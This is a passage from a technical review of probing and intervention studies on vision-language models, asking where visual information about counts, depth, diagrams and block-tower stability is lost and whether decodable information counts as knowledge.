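Strict scoring widens the gap between 65.0% and 3.0%, because an object counts as correct only if every colour is right. The probe correctly identified 94.7% of the colours present in an object and the model 48.2%, which is still a gap of 46 points. An object has 7.7 colours on average, so independent errors at the probe's rate would leave about 66% of objects fully correct, close to the 65.0% it achieved.

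The attention probe's success shows that the details needed for counting survive the connector, in a form that a small network can learn to use from 800 examples. It does not show that the image tokens contain finished counts, because the probe is itself a small counting network. Pang and colleagues' decoding of black stones, one position at a time, did not show this either.

Other connectors may lose more information. Ballout and colleagues found that probe scores usually fell across the connector, except in two of the three InternVL models. Their InternVL figures are doubtful because the vectors listed as coming after the connector are the same length as those before it, and shorter than the ones the language model uses. They may have been taken before the connector's last step. For the other models, we cannot tell from averaged vectors whether information was lost or only changed format.

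*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) shows that a probe can score low at the language model's input and much higher at a later layer. Dan rendered scenes of four to eight simple objects on a flat floor and trained linear probes to predict each object's distance from the camera. For Qwen3-VL-8B, R² was only 0.61 at the input but 0.89 at layer 28. For the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B, it was 0.86 at the input and 0.93 at layer 16.

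Dan interprets the 0.61 as consistent with a loss of spatial information in the connector. But the language model evidently had most of the information later, so the 0.61 alone is not enough to blame the connector for the model's errors. The information may have come through the direct route from the encoder's intermediate layers, from other image tokens through attention, or from the connector's output in a form that a linear probe could not read.

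These privileged probes located each object by its outline, taken from the program that drew the scene. High scores are also possible with little understanding of depth, because on a flat floor seen from above, an object lower in the picture is usually nearer. The same kind of probe reached an R² of 0.87 from exact measurements of the picture alone. The 0.86 therefore shows that roughly this much information about position and size reaches the language model, but not that the encoder had worked out a three-dimensional layout.

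### Inside the language model

For the coloured blocks, the best evidence that the failure occurs after the connector comes from fine-tuning only the language model, on the same 800 objects, with the encoder and connector unchanged. The share of fully correct answers rose from 3.0% to 68.6%. The language model received exactly the same image tokens as before, so these must have contained the information it needed. As with the towers, the fine-tuning may also have taught the language model how to use that information.

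When the experimenters showed the original model the same blocks as separate flat squares, it got all 12 numbers right for 52.4% of the objects. For nearly four fifths of the rest, its only mistake was calling one gold square yellow. It could evidently find coloured squares, count them and fill in the form, so neither the length nor the format of the answer was the problem. With the solid objects, it reported 14.9 cubes on average instead of 11.4. It may have counted cubes twice when they were visible from both sides, but the experimenters did not test this.

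Even after training, the model could not use the counts for every task. The experimenters asked the fine-tuned model which colour or colours were the most common in each object, which can be worked out from the 12 counts. It was right only 35.0% of the time when it answered from the images, but 74.2% of the time when they removed the images and gave it its own earlier counts as text.

Even where the model's counts were exactly right, it named the most common colours correctly in 99.4% of cases from the text and 40.8% from the images, so miscounting does not explain the difference. The model could work out the counts from the image tokens and could find the largest of 12 written numbers, but it did not reliably do both when asked for the most common colour. The tower models that learned to centre the top block but misjudged stability show a similar pattern.

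This result complicates the idea that information is lost in a single place. The language model's weights are the same for both questions, and so are the image tokens if the pictures come first. Yet the details of the picture led to a correct answer far more often for one question than for the other. A probe on the image tokens would give the same score in both cases, so explaining the difference would require probes on the tokens that follow the question.

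In the block experiments, probes recovered quantities such as the total number of cubes and the number of colours about equally well from the encoders of small and large Qwen3.5 models. But when the models were asked for the number of colours, the version with 27 billion parameters was 39 points more accurate than the one with 0.8 billion. Larger language models seem to make better use of similar visual features, though the probes read averaged vectors and may have missed improvements in the larger encoders.

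Ballout and colleagues tested whether information is lost across the whole language model by comparing probes trained on its final layer with probes trained on the encoder's output. When the prompt spelled out which events were impossible, such as a dropped ball stopping in mid-air, the final-layer probes did worse than the encoder probes in all nine models. Compared with a short question, this prompt raised the final-layer probe's score for all the LLaVA-OneVision models and the largest InternVL model but lowered it for all the Qwen models.

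They read this as poor alignment between vision and language. That is plausible, but difficult to test at the final layer, where the language model is predicting the next word and most of the image tokens' earlier content is no longer needed. The paper describes averaging the vision vectors over tokens but does not make clear whether it did the same for the language model's vectors. If it did, the average included final-layer image tokens, which cannot affect the answer, and the longer prompt would have increased the share of text tokens. Probing the answer position at each layer would be more informative.

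The language-model probes still scored above chance on GRASP, so some of the information survived to the end of the model, even though the written answers were barely better than guessing. One of the three ways of collecting answers directly compared the scores for "yes" and "no", but none used calibration to correct for a preference for one of the two words. Such a preference may explain some of the remaining gap.

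### At the answer position

In Dan's scenes, information about depth moves from the image tokens to the text. Each statement names the objects it is about, and a linear probe at the last token of an object's name predicted that object's depth with an R² of 0.88. A probe at the answer position also did better than the model's written answers on the hardest statements, where the obvious visual cue is misleading. When statements about which object is closer were excluded, the probe classified 65.8% of the hardest statements correctly, compared with 51.0% for the written answers.

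This suggests that the answer position received information that the answer did not reflect, although a preference for "True" or "False" could explain some of the difference. But a separate program given only measurements of the picture, and no hidden states, scored 65.2%. The probe may therefore have computed the judgment from positions and sizes, as that program did, instead of finding one that the model had already made.

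*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* gives a clearer example of information that reaches the answer position but is then overridden. The study used pictures such as an ostrich with three legs. When the models gave the familiar but wrong answer, probes at the answer position decoded the correct count in 49.8% of cases for the smaller Qwen model and 62.5% for the larger one. A case counted only if the layer's probe was also over 90% accurate on examples outside its training set. In later layers, the familiar count replaced the correct one.

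This pattern matches the table's row for the answer position. In these cases, the information had passed through the encoder, the connector and the transfer to the text. The percentages may be somewhat high, since success at any one of many layers was enough to count. Half of the smaller model's errors and over a third of the larger model's showed no such signal, and those errors may have started earlier.

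The study compared 197 pairs of pictures that differed in one edit, such as an added leg, to see when the visual information begins to affect the model's answer. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the original pictures and only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138, its answer stayed the same after the edit. For each pair, the researchers measured how far the edit moved the estimate from a layer's probe toward the new count, and how far it moved the model's output scores in the same direction.

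In layers 12 to 23, the two changes were only weakly related. An increase of one standard deviation in the probe's shift went with an increase of 0.12 in the output's shift, compared with 0.88 in layers 24 to 35. Two other models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, also showed a lasting link only in the later part of the language model, starting at 59% and 77% of its depth, respectively.

Some of this is inevitable, since a probe on the last layer's hidden state at the answer position should closely track the output scores, which come directly from that state. The weak link in the middle layers is more interesting. The probe could often read the edited count there, but how strongly it did so poorly predicted how much the answer would change.

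### Answers that no stage computes

Looking for the point where information is lost makes sense only if the information was there to begin with. For some questions, the picture contains every fact the model needs, but the model must combine those facts to produce the answer. Probes may then decode the separate facts at every stage even though the answer is not represented at any stage.

*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (Dai, Wang and Xie, 2026) tested this with pictures of cards. Each card shows an item's cost, weight, colour and type, and which other items it can go with. The model must choose a set that stays within the budgets and meets all the other conditions. With eight cards, it must choose three, and only one of the 56 possible sets is valid.

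The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL read all 8,000 cards correctly when it saw them one at a time. With eight cards in one picture, it answered every question about the separate facts correctly for 362 of 400 pictures. But it chose a valid set for only 5.8% of those 362, about three times the rate of random guessing. Larger models did better but were still far from solving the task. Gemma-3-27B also read every card correctly when it saw them one at a time, and it chose a valid set in 19.75% of cases.

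When Dai and colleagues gave Gemma-3-27B the same facts as text, its success rate rose to only 33.5%. Most of its failures therefore cannot come from the encoder or the connector alone. Finding the right cards wasn't the main obstacle for four smaller models tested on an easier version, in which the prompt described the three cards and asked only for their labels. With eight cards, these models succeeded in 65.75% to 97.5% of cases, compared with 5.75% to 12.5% when they had to work out the set themselves.

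Dai and colleagues also trained linear probes at the answer position to predict whether a given item belonged to the valid set. With eight cards, the AUC was between 0.685 and 0.729 for the four models, where 0.5 is chance. This is weak evidence that the models had solved the problem internally, and Dai and colleagues do not claim that they had. A cheap, light item is more likely to fit within the budgets, so a probe could get above chance using only the item's own cost and weight. A useful comparison would be a probe trained on the facts about each item instead of hidden states.

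The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well combine more facts. Dan tested three newer commercial models, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, with their reasoning set to low. Their hidden states are not public, so he located the failure by giving them the results of intermediate steps as text. If a model succeeds once it is given a certain result, it probably had trouble producing that result from the picture.

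One of his questions was whether an object would fit through the gap between two others. A near object can look wider in the picture than a distant gap that is in fact large enough. Dan measured how much higher a model's accuracy was when comparing widths in the picture gave the right answer than when it gave the wrong one. The table shows this difference in percentage points for the questions about gaps:

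| Model | Picture only | Picture, exact measurements and depths |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 45 | 20 |

When given the objects' true positions on the floor and exact definitions of all five tested relations, the three models answered 99% to 100% of the questions correctly. So they could apply the relations, and their main difficulty was getting the layout from the picture. This is nearly the opposite of the card task, where the models could read the facts but failed to combine them.

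The two small Qwen3-VL models that Dan probed answered only 53.0% and 55.8% of the questions correctly when given the positions as text, less than they achieved from the pictures. Depth was decodable from their hidden states, but they could not apply the relations even when given the layout. Their probe results therefore can't explain the commercial models' errors, which seem to arise earlier.

### Why the studies name different places

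Some of the disagreement comes from where the researchers put their probes. In the block test, they probed the encoder and the connector, so they could tell that the problem began somewhere in the language model, but not where. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance* probed only the answer position, which showed a correct count disappearing but not how the count got there. Ballout and colleagues probed both ends of the language model but nothing in between. No study in this group used the same kind of probe on the same pictures at all six places.

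The tasks also differ in what the language model must do. Naming an object's colour takes little more than finding the right patch. Counting cubes from two sides requires matching the views, and choosing a set of cards requires something like a search. The more work remains after the encoder, the weaker a successful probe on the image tokens is as evidence that the model is close to an answer. Familiar subjects add a complication, because the model has strong priors about an ostrich's legs and presumably few about a random heap of cubes.

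A single model may fail in more than one place on a single task. The ostrich results show this pattern, and Veikherman and colleagues estimated that visual evidence was missing in only some of each model's errors. Zhang also found two points of failure when models matched shapes across two images. A finding that "the bottleneck" lies in the language model is therefore best read as describing most of the errors on one task.

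For simple quantities, there is fairly good evidence that the encoder is not the main place where information is lost. Probes could decode block counts, rough depth and many of the details that make a video impossible from vision features when the models' written answers were poor. But the probes had hundreds or thousands of labelled examples of the exact task, and the models usually had none. An encoder's features can contain enough information for a probe trained on one task, but in a form that a general language model rarely learns to use. Whether that counts as a failure of the encoder or of the language model is partly a matter of taste.

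For towers with one displaced block, the probes on the image tokens already make a loss in the encoder or the connector unlikely. Probing for both the offset and stability at the answer position, at every layer, could show where the information is lost after that. If neither is decodable, the offset is probably not reaching that position. If only the offset is decodable, the model is failing to compare it with half a cube's width. If both are decodable in the middle layers but not at the end, something is displacing them, as in the ostrich pictures. If stability is still decodable from the final hidden state, the fault is in the output scores, where calibration might correct it.

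## Whether the decoded information affects the answer

A probe can decode information that the rest of the model does not use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2021) showed this with text models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Properties such as verb tense made no difference to the correct answer in the training data, but probes could still decode them well above chance, partly because the word vectors the models started with already contained them. A probe could probably also decode the colour of a tower's top cube from a VLM that is judging the tower's stability, although the colour does not affect whether the tower stands.

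To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information in the model's hidden states. The model uses it if the answer then changes in the expected direction, and random changes of the same size do not have this effect. For example, if an edit raises the decoded offset of a stable tower above half a cube's width, the answer should change to "unstable". The comparison with random changes is needed because any large enough disturbance can change an answer.

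### Four kinds of intervention

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased information from the language model BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the probe's direction from the hidden states, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until the probes failed. For a direction *u* of length 1 and an average hidden state μ, one removal is

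*h*′ = *h* − [*u*·(*h* − μ)] *u*

One study erased the directions that encode a property in BERT's representations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting missing words, compared with erasing the same number of random directions. A probe's accuracy on a property poorly predicted how much erasing that property harmed the predictions.

A cruder method replaces a token's whole hidden state with an average over many pictures. This removes everything specific to the picture at that token, including information unrelated to the property.

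Researchers can also run the model on pictures of two towers that differ only in their offset and copy some hidden states from one run into the other. If the answer changes to fit the tower the copied states came from, those states contained something that affects the answer. Copying every image token at the first layer is the same as showing the model the other picture, so the informative swaps involve later layers or only a few tokens.

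Steering adds a chosen direction to the state, *h*′ = *h* + α*u*, where a larger α pushes further.

Erasing and steering both need a direction, and the probe's own weights are often a bad choice. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, *h*₁ = *x* + *n* and *h*₂ = *n*, where *x* is the offset and *n* is brightness, which is unrelated to the offset but varies as much. The best probe subtracts *h*₂ from *h*₁, so its weights are (1, −1). But changing the offset changes only *h*₁, so the state moves along (1, 0). Removing the probe's direction leaves the sum *h*₁ + *h*₂ = *x* + 2*n*, from which a new probe can still predict the offset with an R² of 0.2. Removing (1, 0) leaves only *n*, which carries no information about the offset. Steering along the probe's weights changes the brightness as well as the offset.

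The better direction is easy to estimate by subtracting the average hidden state for pictures with a small offset from the average for pictures with a large one.

### Replacing patches of a diagram

In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's internal states with averages as it processed drawings of five lettered nodes connected by arrows. Qwen3-VL-8B named the colour of node A correctly in 95.5% of cases and its shape in 78.4%. It identified the direction of the arrow between A and B correctly in only 53.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

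The researchers trained linear probes on one image patch at a time. In pilot runs, probes for the colour of node A scored 100% on some patches because they had learned to output whatever colour the patch showed, regardless of the letter. Each set of test drawings had node A in a fixed place, so this shortcut always gave the right answer on the patches there. To block it, the researchers added an equal number of training drawings without a node A, for which the correct output was "absent". When they later moved node A to the other side of the test drawings, the patches with high accuracy moved with it.

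Yoshida and colleagues describe the arrow's direction as linearly decodable even though the model struggles to state it. Their evidence that it is decodable is weak. They counted any accuracy above chance as success, and they scored each layer of image tokens by the patch that did best on the test drawings. With only 200 drawings per layout, the best of many patches could easily exceed the 50% chance level by luck. The paper's appendix also lists arrow direction among the aspects that linear probes capture poorly.

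The intervention replaced every patch on which the probe beat chance. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the model's accuracy after this intervention and its accuracy after the same number of random patches were replaced.

| | Unedited accuracy | Encoder, layer 14 | Encoder, layer 27 | Language model, layer 0 | Layer 18 | Layer 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of node A | 78.4% | −46.7 | −55.7 | −52.0 | −10.4 | 0.0 |
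| Colour of the arrow | 80.6% | −4.8 | −32.9 | −28.8 | −30.7 | 0.0 |
| Direction of the arrow | 53.9% | +0.2 | −0.6 | −0.5 | +1.8 | −0.2 |

Answers about the colour of node A also became less accurate. In a second experiment with flowcharts, replacing the well-decoded patches in the encoder's later layers lowered accuracy by 75 to 77 points more than replacing random patches did.

These results show that the model's answer depends on those patches, but not that the model uses the direction the probe found. Replacing a patch on node A removes the node's letter, shape and colour together, whereas most random patches are presumably blank background. Replacing patches on a different node would be a stricter control.

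The last column is the most relevant to towers. Probe accuracy on the image tokens hardly changed from the first layer of the language model to the last, but by layer 35 replacing the patches had no effect on the answer. The image tokens still contained the information in the later layers, but the answer no longer depended on it there, presumably because attention had already copied it to the question tokens. Being able to decode a tower's stability at every layer is therefore weak evidence of where, or whether, that information affects the answer.

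The test could hardly have detected an effect for the direction of the arrow. The model's accuracy was 3.9 points above chance, so erasing all the information would lower it by only about that much. Even reversing every answer would only turn 53.9% into 46.1%. On the flowcharts, accuracy on this question was 50.0%, as it would be if the model always gave the same answer. A better test would swap states between two drawings that differ only in the arrowhead and measure the change in the margin between the two answers' output scores, since that margin can shift even when the written answer doesn't.

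### Matching shapes across two images

In *Seen but Unsaid*, a recent preprint, Zhang combined erasing, steering and swapping on a matching task. A mark in the first image picks out a shape or point, and the model has to say which of four options in the second image matches it. In the simplest version, both images contain the same four irregular outlines in different positions. Other versions use photographs of the same scene or ask for semantic matches, such as the same body part on two different animals.

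On the exact copies, Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 41% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. An input-matched probe at the answer position scored 64%. A privileged probe, which had the locations of the shapes, scored 100%, but we can learn little about the model from this, because the copies are identical pixel for pixel and the same method was already close to perfect on the encoder's output. Calibrated answers were still 21.3 points below the input-matched probe. The gap was still 19.0 points for shapes that have names, so a lack of words for the outlines does not explain it.

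To test whether the model used the information the probe decoded, Zhang edited the hidden state at the answer position in layer 31 of 36. The weights of a linear probe for four options span three dimensions. Removing these dimensions, or amplifying them by a factor of two or four, changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points on the copies, and by at most 0.2 points in any test with Qwen or InternVL3.5-8B. Random edits of the same size had about the same effect. Steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering in a random direction. Zhang concludes that the model compares the copies but does not use the result in its output.

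The evidence for the second half of this conclusion is weaker than it looks. The same edits also changed nothing on photographs of the same scene, where Qwen was right 77% of the time and must have used some comparison between the images. Since the edits had no effect even there, their lack of effect elsewhere cannot show that the comparison goes unused. Zhang had planned a check on this, which would pass if steering along the probe's direction changed the answers, especially on the photographs. Steering did not change them, and he lists the check as failed. He takes the failure as further evidence that the output does not depend on the probe's direction. That is reasonable, but the output could depend on the same information along another direction. The two-number example shows how removing a probe's direction can leave the information in place, and the paper does not report training a new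 probe after the removal to check for this.

Another of his experiments suggests that the comparison does affect the answers on exact copies. He found 32 attention heads through which the options in the second image attend to the first. When he spread these heads' attention evenly over the first image, keeping its total the same, Qwen's accuracy on the copies fell from 41.2% to 24.0%, about the level of guessing, and the probe's fell from 62.2% to 24.0%. Doing the same to other sets of heads lowered the model's accuracy by at most 3 points, so its above-chance accuracy depended on these 32. It seems that the answer uses part of the comparison and that the probe can extract much more of it.

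Qwen fails on semantic matches in a different way. It answered 43.8% of them correctly and the input-matched probe scored 43.3%, so the probe recovered no more from the answer position than Qwen's answers already showed. A privileged probe on the image tokens did 16.3 points better than one at the answer position. The image tokens therefore contain information about the match that mostly doesn't reach the answer position. Zhang writes that it never gets there, which is a little strong, since Qwen and the input-matched probe both scored well above chance.

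He then trained only the parts of the 32 heads that determine where they attend, about 0.02% of the model's parameters, on 2,000 semantic matches. Accuracy rose by 28.3 points to 71.2%. In InternVL, training 16 such heads raised it by 25.1 points to 60.5%. Training the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers raised accuracy to 67.7% in the first model and 58.4% in InternVL. Most of the gain therefore came from the training itself, and choosing these particular heads added only 2 to 4 points.

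Copying attention patterns between models gives better evidence that these particular heads matter. Zhang also trained adapters in all layers of Qwen, which raised accuracy by 34.8 points in the first training run. He then copied only the 32 heads' attention patterns from the trained model into the original one. This recovered between 35% and 51% of the gain across three training runs, while copying the patterns of random heads recovered at most 7%.

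### Many directions at once

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) found that steering along one probe's direction could fail where steering along many directions worked. They showed the video encoder V-JEPA 2 clips of a ball rolling in a straight line and trained linear probes to predict the sine and cosine of its direction of travel. As in amnesic probing, they repeatedly removed the probe's directions and trained a new probe on what was left. About a third of the way through the encoder, where the direction of travel first becomes easy to decode, they had to remove 40 to 50 dimensions before the probes failed.

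Next they tried to make every clip look as if the ball were travelling at 90 degrees. They measured the result with a separate probe, trained on different clips from those used for the edit. Before the edit, its readings averaged 82.9 degrees from the target. Steering along the directions of one to five probes left an error of more than 50 degrees, but using 20 probes together (40 dimensions) reduced it to 11.9 degrees.

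If this held for VLMs, a failed edit along one probe's direction would be very weak evidence that the information is unused. But so many dimensions may have been needed partly because of the method. Each removal followed the probe's weights, which can point away from the direction in which the states actually change, as in the two-number example. For linear probes, two directions are always enough to erase a sine and a cosine, namely those in which the average state changes with each. Shifting the states along these two should also move any accurate linear probe to the target.

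The study cannot show that the decoded information is used in the sense defined above, because the encoder gives no answers. It shows that researchers can change the decoded direction of travel so that another probe reads the new value, but it does not show that the change would affect a later computation.

Joseph and colleagues also compared the dimensions that encode the ball's direction with those that separate possible from impossible videos. The two sets overlapped no more than random ones would, and the researchers infer that the encoder does not reuse the direction of travel to represent plausibility. The overlap alone doesn't establish this, because a layer could store a tower's offset *x* along one direction and the distance |*x*| along a perpendicular one even though an earlier layer computed |*x*| from *x*.

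### Steering that works without the picture

An edit can also raise a model's accuracy without helping it use the image better. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another from the camera's point of view, and repeated each test with a blank grey image in place of the photograph. The table gives percentages, and guessing would score about 50.

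| Question | Linear probe | Answer with photograph | Answer with grey image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9 | 82.4 | 49.4 |
| Above or below | 94.1 | 58.5 | 59.6 |
| In front or behind | 77.2 | 31.4 | 45.1 |

The improvement in the second row had little to do with what the photograph showed, so it isn't clear evidence of unused knowledge. When the researchers amplified the signal for "above or below" in layers 20 to 24, accuracy rose from 59% to 79%, and answers about left and right hardly changed. But the same edit raised accuracy by 19 points with the grey image, almost as much as the 21 points with the photograph.

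Liao and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward answering "above". The model was right about nearly all the objects that were above but only about 40% of those that were below. This bias can't be the whole explanation, because always giving the same answer would score 50% when accuracy is averaged over the two kinds of case, and with the grey image the model scored 70% before the edit and about 82% after it. The questions must have contained clues, perhaps because a lamp, for example, usually stands above a table. The edit may have worked much like calibrating the answer, by correcting a bias that had hidden these clues. The probe, too, may have relied more on the words than on the picture.

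In the last row, the model did worse with the photograph than without it, and steering moved its answers in the wrong direction. Accuracy stayed at about 33% when the question asked which object was closer instead of which was in front. Information from the picture evidently affects these answers, but in the opposite direction from the one expected, so this case fits the definition of use poorly. There were only 153 such questions, although the researchers report the same reversal in other models.

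A test with the picture removed would also help in interpreting the results of Veikherman and colleagues. They estimated that the evidence for the right answer was present in most of the errors two models made about colours, materials and shapes. Making every text token attend more strongly to the object in question corrected 25.2% of the errors in which their probe had found the evidence and 12% of the others. The difference suggests that the probe detects something the model can use. But the 12% is a better baseline than zero, because any change to a wrong answer has some chance of making it right. About three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained, and the experiment does not show whether the model could have used the evidence in those cases. The edit also relied on the object's marked location, as their privileged probe did.

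### How interventions can mislead

An edit may produce a hidden state that the model would never reach by itself, and the answer may then change only because the state is abnormal. Zhang checked for this by comparing the length of the edited vectors with the normal range. When he blocked the attention from the second image to the first in his 32 heads, accuracy on the copies fell by 17.4 points, but 49% of the cases were outside the normal range, and accuracy among the rest fell by only 3.1 points. This experiment alone would have left the heads' role uncertain. When he spread the attention evenly instead of blocking it, over 95% of the cases stayed within the range, and accuracy among those fell by 18.0 points.

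An edited state can be abnormal even if its length is normal. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that an edit can activate a dormant pathway, a part of the model that could affect the answer but plays no role on ordinary inputs. Suppose a model's state consists of two numbers. The first is −1 for stable towers and 1 for unstable ones, but no later part of the model uses it. The second is always 0, but if it became positive, the model would answer "unstable". A stable tower then has the state (−1, 0) and an unstable one (1, 0). If we replace the stable tower's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the unstable tower's, its state becomes (0, 1), and the answer changes to "unstable".

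This edit does not show that the model uses the diagonal direction to judge stability, although it seems to. The number that contained the information had no effect on the answer, which changed because the edit also altered the other number, which contained no information. A comparison with random directions would not expose the mistake, because they would rarely produce such a consistent result. Checking the vector's length would not expose it either, because the edit leaves the length unchanged. It would help to test each number, or each direction within the edited part, separately. It would also help to compare the edited state with states from real pictures, none of which would have a 1 in second place.

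Backup routes cause the opposite error, because if a model has two ways to pass on the same information, disabling one may change nothing. For example, in the Qwen model trained with Zhang's all-layer adapters, restoring the 32 heads' old attention patterns removed only 13% to 17% of the gain, much less than copying the new patterns into the original model had recovered. The trained model apparently did not need much of what those heads had learned.

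A failed edit can mean that the model does not use the information. It can also mean that the edit used the wrong direction, came at too late a layer or was too small, or that another pathway in the model compensated for it. A failure is much more informative if the same edit works in a case where the model is known to use the information.

### Editing the offset of a tower

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues decoded the offset and stability of towers but do not report editing these values inside the model, so their study does not show whether either affects the answer. Towers with one displaced block would suit an editing experiment well, because the correct answer changes at a known offset.

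The experimenters could first estimate how the average hidden state changes with the offset at each layer. If *d* is the average change per centimetre, they can move a picture's decoded offset from *x* to a chosen value *x*\* with

*h*′ = *h* + (*x*\* − *x*) *d*

This would probably work poorly on the image tokens, where the offset is encoded mostly by which patches show the top cube, so no single direction can represent it. The question tokens and the answer position are more promising, but the offset can be edited only where probes can decode it.

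Suppose the cubes are 10 cm wide, the top one sits 3 cm to the right, and the model answers "stable". Editing the offset to 4 cm should leave the answer unchanged, but editing it to 6 cm or −6 cm (6 cm to the left) should change it to "unstable". The output margin for "stable" should be positive between −5 and 5 cm and negative outside that range.

The change on both sides would be strong evidence, because an edit that only makes one answer more likely could not produce it. Such an edit would push towards "unstable" in one direction and towards "stable" in the other. The experimenters should measure calibrated margins instead of written answers. They could also ask about the colour of the top cube, which the edit should not affect, and repeat the test with random directions of the same length.

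The models that Schulze Buschoff and colleagues trained would provide the missing positive control. One scored 0.943 on stability, so its answers must depend on the offset or on something closely related to it. Another learned to state how far to move the top cube, so raising its decoded offset by 2 cm should make it state a move 2 cm further to the left. If the edits work in these models but not in the base model at any layer, the base model probably does not use the offset when it judges stability. If the edits also fail in the trained models, the problem is with the method.

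The effect of an edit also depends on the layer. Once a model has compared the offset with half a cube's width, changing the offset no longer affects the answer, even though a probe may still decode it. If, for example, edits changed the answer only up to layer 20, that would suggest that the model makes the comparison at around that depth.

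## When decodable information counts as knowledge

When a linear probe can tell from a VLM's hidden states which towers will fall, and the model itself answers wrongly, it is tempting to conclude that the model knows more than it says. The conclusion rests on an argument with four steps:

1. A tower's stability is decodable from the model's hidden states.
2. The model therefore represents stability.
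3. What a model represents, it could use.
4. The model therefore has the competence to judge towers, and only its performance fails.

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues reason in nearly this way, taking decodability to suggest competence and describing the relevant physical variables as "already represented in the models but not recruited for generalization". Yet they also conclude that the trained models learned task-specific shortcuts instead of true physical intuitions. Both claims can be true only if a model can represent stability without having any intuition about it, so whether they are consistent depends on what "represent" means.

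The first step of the argument is the safest. The probes did well at every layer on pictures they had not trained on. But *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, points out that a probe's score depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the model. "Stability is decodable" therefore means only that a logistic regression can separate stable from unstable towers in pictures with a fixed camera and one displaced cube. A defender of the argument can accept this narrower claim, but then the conclusion is also limited to competence at towers of this kind.

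### From decodable to represented

Machine-learning researchers often call any internal state of a network a representation. In that sense the second step is trivial, because every hidden state is a representation, whatever it contains. The argument needs a stronger sense, in which a state is about something. Usage varies even among neuroscientists. According to the paper *What are we talking about?*, they apply the term to anything from a simple correlation with a stimulus to a true offline model of the world.

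The best defence of the second step relies on the idea that mental representation is a matter of carrying information, as smoke does about fire and a thermometer does about temperature. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that if this is right, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. A probe that succeeds on new pictures shows that the hidden states carry information about stability, so on this view they represent it.

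A digital camera is a problem for this view. In simple silhouettes of these towers, a weighted sum of pixel values can separate stable towers from unstable ones, so a linear probe could read stability directly from the camera's sensor. Yet nobody would say that the camera knows a tower will fall.

*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) offers a way to explain the difference. A rock can convey information just as a thermometer does, but only the thermometer has the function of representing temperature. Only a representation can be false, because information in this sense is always true. The camera's function is to record light, so a faulty pixel gets the brightness wrong, but no state of the sensor would count as a mistake about stability.

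One fair reply is that a VLM is not much like a camera, because training shaped its hidden states and later layers process them further. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), the functions that matter for representation need not come from biological evolution, and they depend partly on the downstream systems that use a state. But training presumably shaped the image tokens to be useful for producing text about pictures, which often depends on what things are and where they are, and seldom on whether a pile of blocks will topple. The reply therefore gives much more support to the claim that the image tokens represent where the cubes are than to the claim that they represent stability.

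Another difficulty is what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose the hidden states have a high value along one direction for every stable tower in the study. In these pictures a tower is stable exactly when its top cube covers the centre line, so the direction could represent either fact. Suppose we then show the model a tower of two cubes that both cover the centre line but sit too far apart, so that the upper one falls. If the value is still high, the model has either misrepresented the tower as stable or correctly represented that its top cube covers the centre line. The correlation in the original pictures can't show which, but knowing what later layers do with the signal would help.

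Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these concerns into three criteria for saying that a model's hidden states represent a property:

- **Information:** the states carry information about the property, which a successful probe can show.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform the task. If an intervention reduces the information but leaves the states otherwise unchanged, the model should do worse.
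- **Misrepresentation:** a state can get the property wrong, and so lead the rest of the model to treat the input as something it isn't.

The second criterion is the hardest to test because nobody knows in advance how the later layers decode the information. Harding treats probes as proxies for the ways those layers might decode it, and requires the intervention to reduce the information that every plausible probe can extract, not just one.

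Harding offers her criteria as building blocks for a theory, and philosophers disagree about the details. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third criterion and objects that tying representation to a particular task makes explanations less general. But philosophers commonly require that a system do something with its information. Nicholas Shea, for example, requires internal states that stand in an exploitable relation to the world and interact in internal processes, in the service of some task. The published probes of the base model in the tower study meet only Harding's first criterion.

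### From represented to usable

If representing something includes using it, the third step is true almost by definition, but the second no longer follows from the first, because a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information. If representing something only means carrying information about it, the second step follows but the third is doubtful. The argument seems convincing partly because the meaning of "represent" changes between the second step and the third.

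One could still defend the third step as a claim only that the model *could* use the information. It evidently could, because very small adapters were enough to get the offset into a model's answers. Models that had learned to move the top cube also later learned to judge stability faster than the base model did.

How much this shows depends on what "could" means. With enough training, a network could learn to use almost anything that its input contains, but we don't usually say that a system knows everything it could learn. Anyone who claims that a model could use some information should therefore state how much training this would take, such as the number of labelled examples or training steps, and compare the model with one that lacks the supposed representation. A network with the same structure and random weights would be a reasonable choice.

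A model may also use information for one purpose and not for another. The fine-tuned model in the block-counting experiment reported correct counts from the pictures but often failed to name the most common colour. Harding's account can explain this because it treats representation as relative to a task, so the counts can play a role in one task and none in the other. If representation is not relative to a task, we would say that the model represents the counts but sometimes fails to use them. The second description is simpler, but an evaluator can infer only from the first that success at counting does not guarantee success at comparing.

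### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance in 1965. Competence is what a speaker knows about a language, and performance is how the speaker uses it on a given occasion. People who know how to conjugate "swim" sometimes say "swimmed", and they get lost in sentences with several nested clauses because their memory is limited. An English speaker who does not understand Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the knowledge itself.

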